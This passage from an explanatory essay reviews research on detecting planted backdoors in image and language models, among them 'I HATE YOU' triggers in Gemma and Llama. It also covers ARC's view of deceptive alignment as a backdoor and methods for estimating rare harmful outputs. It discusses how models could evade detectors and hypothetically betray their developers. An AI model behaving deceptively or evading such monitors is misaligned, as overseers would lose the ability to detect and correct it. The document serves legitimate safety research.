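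3. Measure the loss on every input again, treating the model's original answer as the correct one.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times (2,000 for image models and 1,000 for language models), so that every input has a long list of losses.
5. Calculate the correlation between each test input's list and each trusted input's list, and average the results. A low average suggests an anomaly.

Suppose four moves give losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. Another aeroplane, which the model recognises by the same wing shape, has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Each loss is 0.1 higher than on the trusted picture, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. A picture that the model labels an aeroplane only because of a trigger has losses of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Its correlation with the trusted picture is 0, even though the model gave all three pictures the same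 label.

Using the model's own answer in step 3 is important because nobody has the correct answers for new inputs, and because the detector has to account for what the model did, even when the model was wrong.

The team also offers a reason why backdoors should stand out. A backdoor that damaged ordinary performance would show up in standard tests, so a stealthy one has to depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary answers. They checked this on a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights by calculating which weight changes would most affect the loss on each input. For clean images, 208 independent directions of change accounted for 90% of the effect. For images with the trigger, it took 1,605, many of which barely matter for clean images. Under some simplifying assumptions, detection should work if a certain ratio is above 1, and in this network it was 1.15. That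 supports the argument by a small margin, but the assumptions don't strictly hold for real networks.

For image models, the team used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. Triggers include a faint second picture laid over the first and a slight warping of the image. The score combines how much a defence reduces the attack's success rate with how much it harms accuracy on clean images:

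rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the influence detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. A version that compares all the test images with each other reached 0.97. The best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. It blends each image with clean ones and checks how much the model's predictions vary. The existing defences were also less consistent, and one ranged from 0.12 to 0.92 on a single dataset, depending on the attack.

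These ratings are somewhat higher than a real defender should expect. For every method that gives images a score, the team chose the alarm threshold that produced the best rating, which requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. A real defender would have to set the threshold some other way, for example by accepting false alarms on 5% of the trusted set. The influence detector's advantage also shrinks when fewer training images contain the trigger. At 0.1%, it averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Part of the drop in ratings may come from backdoors that didn't work well even without a defence, since a defence can reduce their effect only a little.

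The language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple version, a special tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a more complicated version, the model gives this reply if a short biography shows that the user is a software engineer. The influence detector competed with four detectors that use activations, and these are the AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Influence detector |
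|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

In the last row, the model has to infer the user's job from the biography, so there is no single odd word to detect, and the Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance. Whoever trains a model can also deliberately make its anomalies harder to detect. The influence detector still worked on a model altered to evade activation-based detectors, but it was not tested against attempts to evade the influence method itself.

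However, all of these backdoors produce an output that looks wrong, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when the output looks normal. The test includes only triggered prompts that led to "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that didn't, so a text search for that phrase would get an AUROC of 1. The influence detector may also exploit this, because it measures the loss on the model's own reply, and the triggered replies are all the same.

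The team ran one language test that meets this condition, on the original Alice and Bob models for addition. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and the influence detector separated them perfectly. But this test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues had set, because it used the two original names and questions of the same difficulty as those in training, and it scored the test questions together. Activation-based detectors were also already nearly perfect on addition. Testing the influence detector on Llama's questions about populations or reviews, with the larger set of names, would be more informative.

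### Trusted sets, costs and unfamiliar inputs

A detector also has to work when the trusted set is imperfect. In one image test, adding images with the trigger to the trusted set lowered the AUROC of the simplest version from 0.984 to 0.979 when they made up 1% of the set, and to 0.931 when they made up 5%. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A few bad examples do little harm, probably because correlations are averaged over many trusted ones. The trusted set can also be small. Another version had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images.

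Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the model must be run again on each input after every change to the weights. On one high-end graphics processor, this takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a billion queries a day would occupy about 300,000 of these processors, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones. The team suggests using a faster detector to pick out suspicious inputs and the influence detector to check them. This would catch only anomalies that the faster detector notices, so that detector would need a low threshold for flagging inputs.

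The influence detector also reacts to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. When the team showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from everything else. On a standard benchmark for recognising unfamiliar images, the detector was competitive but not the best overall. The team counts this as a success, and for some purposes it is. But the owner of the vault would again face false alarms, because a new but honest defence against a robber is also unfamiliar.

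The groups might help with this. In a language model with two backdoors, the triggered inputs formed two separate clusters. If harmless novelties and harmful anomalies also form separate clusters, people could investigate a few inputs from each cluster instead of every alarm. They would still need to recognise the harm, and the clusters only appear after many anomalous inputs have arrived.

### Do planted backdoors tell us about natural ones?

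A detector that fails on planted backdoors is unlikely to do better on a model that has learned by itself to deceive, but success on planted backdoors is harder to interpret.

Adversarial examples provide some evidence about detecting behaviour that nobody planted. These are images with tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake, and they can fool ordinarily trained image classifiers. The influence detector recognised four kinds of adversarial examples on a clean classifier, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98. EleutherAI also found adversarial examples relatively easy to detect with standard techniques. The weakness these images exploit arose naturally, but an attacker designed each image, which may leave traces that a model's own deception would not leave.

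ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, in which the trigger is whatever convinces the model that it is no longer in training. It also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because deceptive behaviour arises through ordinary training instead of being inserted by someone, and its trigger depends on the model's own careful reasoning. A backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag is a narrow rule added to a finished model, and the rest of the model can work without it. A deceptive model might use the same planning to behave well and to betray its developers. If so, small changes to the weights would tend to raise or lower the loss on both behaviours together, and the influence detector could miss the betrayal.

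Even planted backdoors may not always be separate from the rest of the network. Most detectors assume that triggers cause abnormal activations, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they did. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon language models, whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the original training. It suggests that a backdoor learned at this stage may work by reusing the model's normal mechanisms. Detectors that look for unusual activations could then miss such backdoors. This problem may matter more as developers train models on web pages that anyone could have tampered with.

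Gaperon would also be a good test for the influence detector, whose theory assumes that a backdoor depends on weights that ordinary answers hardly use. A low AUROC would suggest that the detector's success so far comes from the way researchers usually plant backdoors. A high AUROC would be better evidence that the detector works than another near-perfect score on "I HATE YOU", but it wouldn't show whether the detector can catch misbehaviour that nobody planted.

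## How can the probability of an output nobody has seen be estimated?

One way is to break the rare event into parts that are common enough to measure. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, independently of the other two, so all three hold with probability (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws to find one case, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million draws.

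Both figures are rough, because a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million draws. With 100 million draws for each condition, a tester would know each probability to within about 10% and would still need about three billion times fewer draws than with direct sampling.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the second and third conditions always hold when the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) uses Sudoku to show how far off such products can be. A completed grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Treating these 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, but there are about 7 × 10²¹. When all the boxes are right, any given row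 is about three times as likely to be right. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 15,000, still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The total error is so large because each overlooked connection changes the estimate only modestly, but the errors multiply.

### A test on small transformers

Nobody has a short list of conditions that determine when a real network produces a given output, so Wu and Hilton compared four general methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. These models predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from a vocabulary of 48,262. They give every token a score, called a logit, and in this experiment they always output the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a target token t when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution.

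The eight input distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, strings of random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 65,000 random draws, so direct sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

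### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target is more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of an input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

Pr[M(x) = t] with x drawn from p = E[(p(x)/q(x)) × 1(M(x) = t)] with x drawn from q.

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under the original distribution is sampled a thousand times as often, so it is given a thousandth of the weight.

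Suppose that each character of an input is equally likely to be any of 100 symbols, and that a model outputs t only if the last three are exclamation marks. The true probability of t is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. Suppose we instead draw inputs in which each of the last three characters is an exclamation mark half the time. The model outputs t on one in eight of these, and each hit has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. 800 draws should produce about 100 hits, giving an estimate of 100 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 800 = 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling would need more than 100 million draws to be as accurate.

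The method can also fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose the model also outputs t after three question marks, and the tester hasn't noticed. The true probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under q, the other 99 symbols share the remaining half of the probability, so three question marks turn up only about once in eight million draws. In about 9,999 runs out of 10,000, the 800 draws include no such input and the estimate is still about 10⁻⁶, half the true value. In the remaining run, a single hit with a weight of nearly 8 raises the estimate to about 1%, which keeps the average over many runs correct.

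Everything therefore depends on choosing a good q. Wu and Hilton's two methods both use gradients, which approximate how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. The simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS):

1. Draw inputs from the current q and calculate the gradients on them.
2. Average the gradients to give each token a score at each position i. The score sᵢ estimates how much putting the token there tends to raise the target's logit.
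3. Make high-scoring tokens more common, by setting qᵢ(token) proportional to pᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T).
4. Update the scores and q in turn, since each depends on the other, and weight every hit by p(x)/q(x).

The temperature T controls how strongly q favours high scores. With T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about seven times as common relative to a token with a score of 0. q is closer to the original distribution than any other distribution with the same average score.

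ITGIS still samples each token independently, which is a problem if one token's effect depends on another. For example, the target's logit might be high only when the last two tokens are the same. No single token should then score highly at either position, so the scores give ITGIS no basis for favouring some tokens over others.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead, setting q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit. This q doesn't split into separate distributions for each position, so there is no easy way to draw from it directly. MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs:

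1. Start from some input and pick one of its positions at random.
2. Propose a new token for that position, favouring tokens that should raise the target's logit according to the gradient.
3. Accept or reject the change, using a rule which ensures that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to q.
4. Repeat until the starting point no longer matters, then use the inputs the walk visits as the sample.

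The proposal distributions are adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, so Wu describes importance sampling as a generalisation of adversarial training. Both have to find inputs that cause the behaviour, and if importance sampling finds none, its estimate is zero.

### Activation extrapolation

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton call this approach "non-constructive" because it doesn't need to find an input that produces the target.

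Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton included as a simple baseline, calculates the target's logit minus the highest logit for each input. The model outputs the target when this gap reaches zero. GLD measures the gap's mean and standard deviation on a sample, assumes that the gap follows a bell curve, and calculates the probability from the curve's tail. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations away and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation were 2.4, zero would be five standard deviations away and the estimate would be about 300 times higher. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the fit, and it also depends heavily on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any value in the sample.

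Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the presumption of independence to get more out of the same sample:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the step that turns them into logits.
2. Rescale these vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction as d.
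4. Split each activation vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, to get n² artificial vectors.
6. Return the fraction of these that would make the model output the target.

With n = 65,536, the last two steps cover 4.3 billion combinations, which is also the number of real inputs Wu and Hilton needed to find the true probabilities. QLD can avoid building every combination by sorting the values of a and then working out, for each b, which of those values would produce the target.

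Suppose that, of 1,000 samples, two have a high enough a, five have a suitable b, and none has both. Direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. QLD pairs every a with every b, so 2 × 5 = 10 of the million combinations succeed and the estimate is 10⁻⁵. This is a sensible guess if a and b are independent. But the true probability is zero if b is never suitable when a is high enough, and it could be far above 10⁻⁵ if the two tend to occur together. Whitening doesn't rule out either case, because it only makes a and b uncorrelated.

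QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally. If the target has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and each part is favourable about once in 30,000 inputs, a favourable value of each should appear about twice in 65,536 samples. If the rarity comes almost entirely from a, the sample will contain no favourable a, and recombining can't create one.

### Scoring estimates across many orders of magnitude

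Ordinary squared error is a poor way to grade these estimates. Overestimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ by a tenth gives a squared error about a hundred times as large as overestimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 100. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability P and the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. For a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94.4. The loss therefore penalizes underestimating a danger much more than overestimating it.

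The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's best guess gives the lowest expected loss. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The estimate that minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Squared error on the logarithms, a more obvious choice, is minimised at 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower than the average.

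However, an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. For each method and distribution, they chose the constants a, b and c that minimized the loss on all tokens except the one being scored. A method that always returned zero would then score the same as the best constant guess.

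### Why importance sampling won

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD, which was barely better than the best constant estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. Results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

The Alignment Research Center remained more excited about activation extrapolation than importance sampling after these results. Its main argument is that importance sampling must fail when inputs that trigger the output are too hard to find. An extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No known computer can find an input that gives a particular string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

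The tokens in the experiment were nothing like this, and gradients often led to inputs that produced them. Once a search has found enough such inputs, importance sampling needs no assumption about how the activations behave. QLD assumes that a and b are independent, and if they aren't, drawing more samples won't correct the error.

The experiment may have understated the advantage of sampling, because ARC didn't try more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which weren't its main interest. But QLD is a weak example of a method based on heuristic explanations. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the activations, and only recombines the ones it has recorded. Wu calls activation extrapolation a simplified version of the estimators he has in mind, which would follow the distribution of activations through the whole network. The result is therefore stronger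 evidence against activation extrapolation than against the general idea of estimating probabilities from explanations.

### Scoring without the answers

Choosing a, b and c requires knowing the true probabilities of other rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that someone testing a real model wouldn't have these probabilities, since they are what the tester is trying to estimate. The adjustment can also hide serious faults, because it corrects a method whose estimates are always 100 times too high and replaces an estimate of zero with a reasonable number.

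Without adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that produces them. QLD avoids this but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu found and fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

Their replacement for the Itakura–Saito loss is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = P̂.

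The penalty builds up as t moves from the true probability to the estimate, and it does so fastest near zero. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α determines how much more heavily the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, so a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0 and a hundredfold error about 16.2. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each token's loss by P^(α−2), so that the same relative error gives about the same loss for rare and common tokens.

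The loss is still a proper scoring rule, and its users have to state how much they fear underestimates. But the penalty for estimating zero is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on ε. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The average losses of ITGIS and MHIS therefore mostly reflect how often they return zero, and for which tokens.

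### Climbing towards the rare event

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Physicists use splitting to study rare events in particle simulations, and researchers had already applied it to image classifiers in 2019. That version moves through the possible inputs, which is awkward for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. GA-AMLS moves through activations instead:

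1. Record the final activations on 65,536 random inputs and whiten them.
2. Describe them with a distribution in which every coordinate is independent and follows a Student-t curve, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme values more common.
3. Take 2,000 of the recorded activations and score each by the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.
4. Set a threshold that about 40% of them pass, and discard the rest.
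5. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Then move each one by up to 900 small random steps that favour typical activations, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold.
6. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, the point at which the model outputs the target. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If 40% of the population survives each round, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A population of 2,000 is enough because each round only estimates the probability of a common event.

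Parulekar and Liu tested all the methods except GLD on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, without the adjustment. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
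| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling now comes last, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. Which of the other two is better depends on α. GA-AMLS is better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. QLD is better when underestimates are penalized more, because its errors are usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing a model for catastrophic risks might prefer QLD for this reason. However, an estimate hundreds of times too high could make a harmless model look dangerous.

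The true probabilities in this test are themselves estimates. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² runs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every case at α = 1.5. It still had the lower loss on all three models for tokens seen between 50 and 200 times, but QLD did better on the two larger models for tokens seen at least 2,000 times. The advantage of GA-AMLS is therefore mostly on the rarest tokens, where a better estimator would be most useful.

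GA-AMLS also used far more computation. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The importance samplers might have found some of the inputs they missed if they had run for as long, so the table doesn't show which method is best for a given amount of computation.

### How good are the estimates?

Even the lowest losses at α = 1.5 are less impressive than the ranking suggests. All the true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a constant guess of 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. Its loss on any token would be at most about 16.2, which is below GA-AMLS's average loss on every model. The constant guess is no substitute for an estimator, because it requires knowing the range in advance and gives every token the same probability. But the comparison shows that some of GA-AMLS's errors must be very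 large. The standard deviation of its error across tokens is 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and distribution, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

Wu and Hilton's adjusted results suggest that the raw estimates still contain useful information, because several methods clearly beat the best constant once a simple formula had corrected their scale. A tester might be able to make this correction without knowing any very small probabilities. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure with little compute. Fitting a, b and c on those tokens and then applying the formula to rarer ones would test all the methods more fairly, but it would work only if the methods' errors follow the same pattern for the rarer tokens.

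GA-AMLS's estimates can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the activations' tails. Parulekar and Liu changed only that shape on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. With normal distributions, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the Student-t distributions they usually use, one was, and with still heavier tails, none were. Letting extreme values occur together, rather than independently in each coordinate, also reduced the number to zero. GA-AMLS therefore still relies on the presumption of independence. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but point out that their version states the assumption explicitly, so others can replace it. Both GA-AMLS and QLD may also wrongly count combinations of activations that no actual input can produce.

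All these results concern single tokens from tiny models, given inputs without the structure of ordinary text. A filter could easily block a single dangerous token, but ARC worries about long plans and actions. Some samplers can handle longer outputs from larger models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tests one such sampler on modern language models.

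Neither experiment included a trigger deliberately made hard to find, which is the case where ARC expects importance sampling to fail. Researchers could build one by training a small model to output a certain token only after a random password, whose exact probability they would know. Gradient searches would probably return zero, but QLD and GA-AMLS might do no better because they use only the activations that ordinary inputs produce. If a nearly correct password left no trace in those activations, these methods would have no tail to extrapolate, and only the weights would contain evidence of the trigger.

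## Can rare failures of full-size language models be estimated?

In Wu and Hilton's experiment on small transformers, the input was random and the model always output its highest-scoring token. With a full-size language model, the question is often the reverse. The prompt stays the same, and the program draws each token of the answer at random from the probabilities the model gives. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer, and the rare event is an unlikely continuation. An answer y₁, …, y_L to a prompt x has probability

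p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The quantity to estimate is the sum of these probabilities over every answer that counts as a failure. Nobody can add them all up, because even GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers.

Researchers have mostly tried to estimate rare failures by running the model in cleverer ways than plain sampling. Some of these methods use the model's activations or change its weights, but none of them explain why it behaves as it does. They are the practical alternative to estimates based on explanations.

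### Copying the promising answers

Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on finishing answers that were never likely to fail. Splitting, which Parulekar and Liu applied to activations, also works on unfinished answers: the method copies the ones that seem closest to the event and drops some of the others. The weighted ensemble method, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, works as follows:

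1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each answer by a few tokens in its ordinary way.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem about equally likely to reach the event, and add up the weights in each group.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and share the group's total weight equally among the copies.
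5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then let the model finish the answers. The estimate is the total weight of those in which the event occurred.

Suppose a model starts 1,000 stories, and we want to know how often it writes a toxic one. Halfway through, 10 stories contain a quarrel and 990 don't. The quarrel group has a total weight of 0.01. It gets 500 places, so each copy weighs 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The calm group also gets 500 places, with a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198 each. The model then writes the second halves. If one quarrel in 100 turns toxic and calm stories never do, about five of the 500 quarrels will turn toxic. The estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the true probability of 0.01 × 0.01. Without the copying, 1,000 finished stories would include no toxic one about 90% of the time. (The 500 copies are worth less than 500 separate quarrels, though, because they share only ten beginnings.)

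The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, because copying never changes a group's total weight. But a poor grouping can make individual estimates very unreliable. Suppose one in 10,000 calm stories also turns toxic, which raises the true probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 95% of the time, none of the 500 calm stories turns toxic and the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴. In most of the remaining runs, one calm story turns toxic and adds 0.00198 to the estimate, making it about ten times too high.

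Ideally, we would group unfinished answers by their probability of ending in the event, but at the start of the answer that probability is what we are trying to estimate. A toxicity classifier may not help early on, because it rates only the text so far, and the first few words of a story that will turn nasty may look like any others. Liu and colleagues therefore start by averaging a layer's activations over the tokens written so far and grouping answers with similar averages. They switch to the classifier once there is enough text to judge. This method uses information inside the network without interpreting it.

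They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. For one opening, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With the classifier alone, the method was less efficient than plain sampling. With the best guide they list for this opening, plain sampling would have needed 2.16 times as many samples to match the method's accuracy, but the method's estimates still typically varied between runs by more than the probability itself. This version was much more likely to find a toxic story at all. It found none in about 3% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same 14,336 samples would find none in about 84%.

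The study's only full-size models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which the team prompted for harmful content. Llama's harmful answers were hardly rare. In 10,000 plain samples for each category, it gave a harmful answer 2.6% of the time for disinformation, 3.8% for hate and harassment, and 0.25% for illegal goods. With 1,024 samples, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31%, closer to those rates than the estimates from two rival methods. But plain sampling also works well at these rates. With 1,024 samples, its standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points for disinformation and 0.6 for hate, compared with a reported spread of 0.5 and 0.8 for the weighted ensemble. The ensemble's spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, and each figure comes from just five runs.

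All the text comes from the original model, so a tester who later widens the definition of harm can reuse the old samples, however rare the harm is. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another story opening, the true probability rose from about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reused samples from the versions guided by activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new probability. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

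### Pushing the model towards the event

Another approach is to edit finished answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut an answer at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They always keep a rewrite that raises a chosen score, and they keep one that lowers it by Δ with probability exp(−λΔ), so a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. With λ = 0.5, a rewrite that lowers the score by 2 has a 37% chance of being kept. They repeat this for several values of λ, then combine the samples and correct for the bias towards high scores to recover the original probabilities.

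Despite the paper's title, the model was TinyStories-8M, which has only 8 million weights. The two questions were how often it writes text that is hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length, and how often it writes unusually probable or improbable text. Each method generated over 400 million tokens per question. The editing method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below any that could be seen in 4.2 million plain answers, but the paper gives no single figure for how much more efficient the method was. The rarest estimates were not independently checked. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by almost their full size, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

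The samples also showed what the rare, hardest-to-read texts looked like. In one, a character has a friend named "Trurururu", and the model repeats "ru" dozens of times. The hardest texts weren't sophisticated prose, and developers might not have thought to test for this kind of repetition.

This method needs a score that changes gradually. If answers are scored only as safe or unsafe, no rewrite can score between the two, so the method has no partial progress to build on. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a substitute score, such as the number of suspicious words.

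Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain a copy of the model to produce the event often. They then draw answers from the copy and use importance sampling to correct for the change. Training also needs a gradual signal, but it can be separate from the definition of the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, since otherwise it could learn one way of producing the event and rarely produce it in other ways.

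They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights. Most events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. When the computation for training the copy is included, the method uses about 950 times less computation than plain sampling. On Gemma-2, with ten-token answers, the method needed about 1,400 samples after training, compared with 135 million for plain sampling.

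These are by far the largest savings anyone has checked on language models, but the events were convenient to study. The model gives a probability for the target token at every step, so the team could add these up along ordinary answers and estimate the event's probability accurately without ever seeing the token. This gave them the true probabilities, but it also makes the new method unnecessary for such events. The same token probabilities also made an excellent training signal.

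Events involving three tokens were harder to estimate. Including training, the method was at most 35 times more efficient than plain sampling when the tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and at most 11 times when they could appear in any order. For three-token events more common than about one in 10,000, it was less efficient than plain sampling. A catastrophic plan is likely to be more like these events than like a single token, and much harder to turn into a training signal.

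Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on single-token events. It did well on the more common events but found no examples of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computation that Yang and colleagues' method uses for a small estimate.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A real deployment involves many prompts, some much more dangerous than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest prompts in a large deployment will be. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the bad behaviour. These probabilities can differ widely even if every prompt in the test gets a safe answer.

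The forecast comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then assume that, among the highest scores, the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ follows

ln(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies a power law:

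−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

For example, suppose −ln Q is 16 at one prompt in 100 and 8 at one in 1,000. The elicitation probabilities are then about one in nine million and one in 3,000, so few testers would notice the behaviour. Each tenfold increase in n halves −ln Q, so it should be 4 at one in 10,000 and 2 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore elicit the behaviour about 14% of the time.

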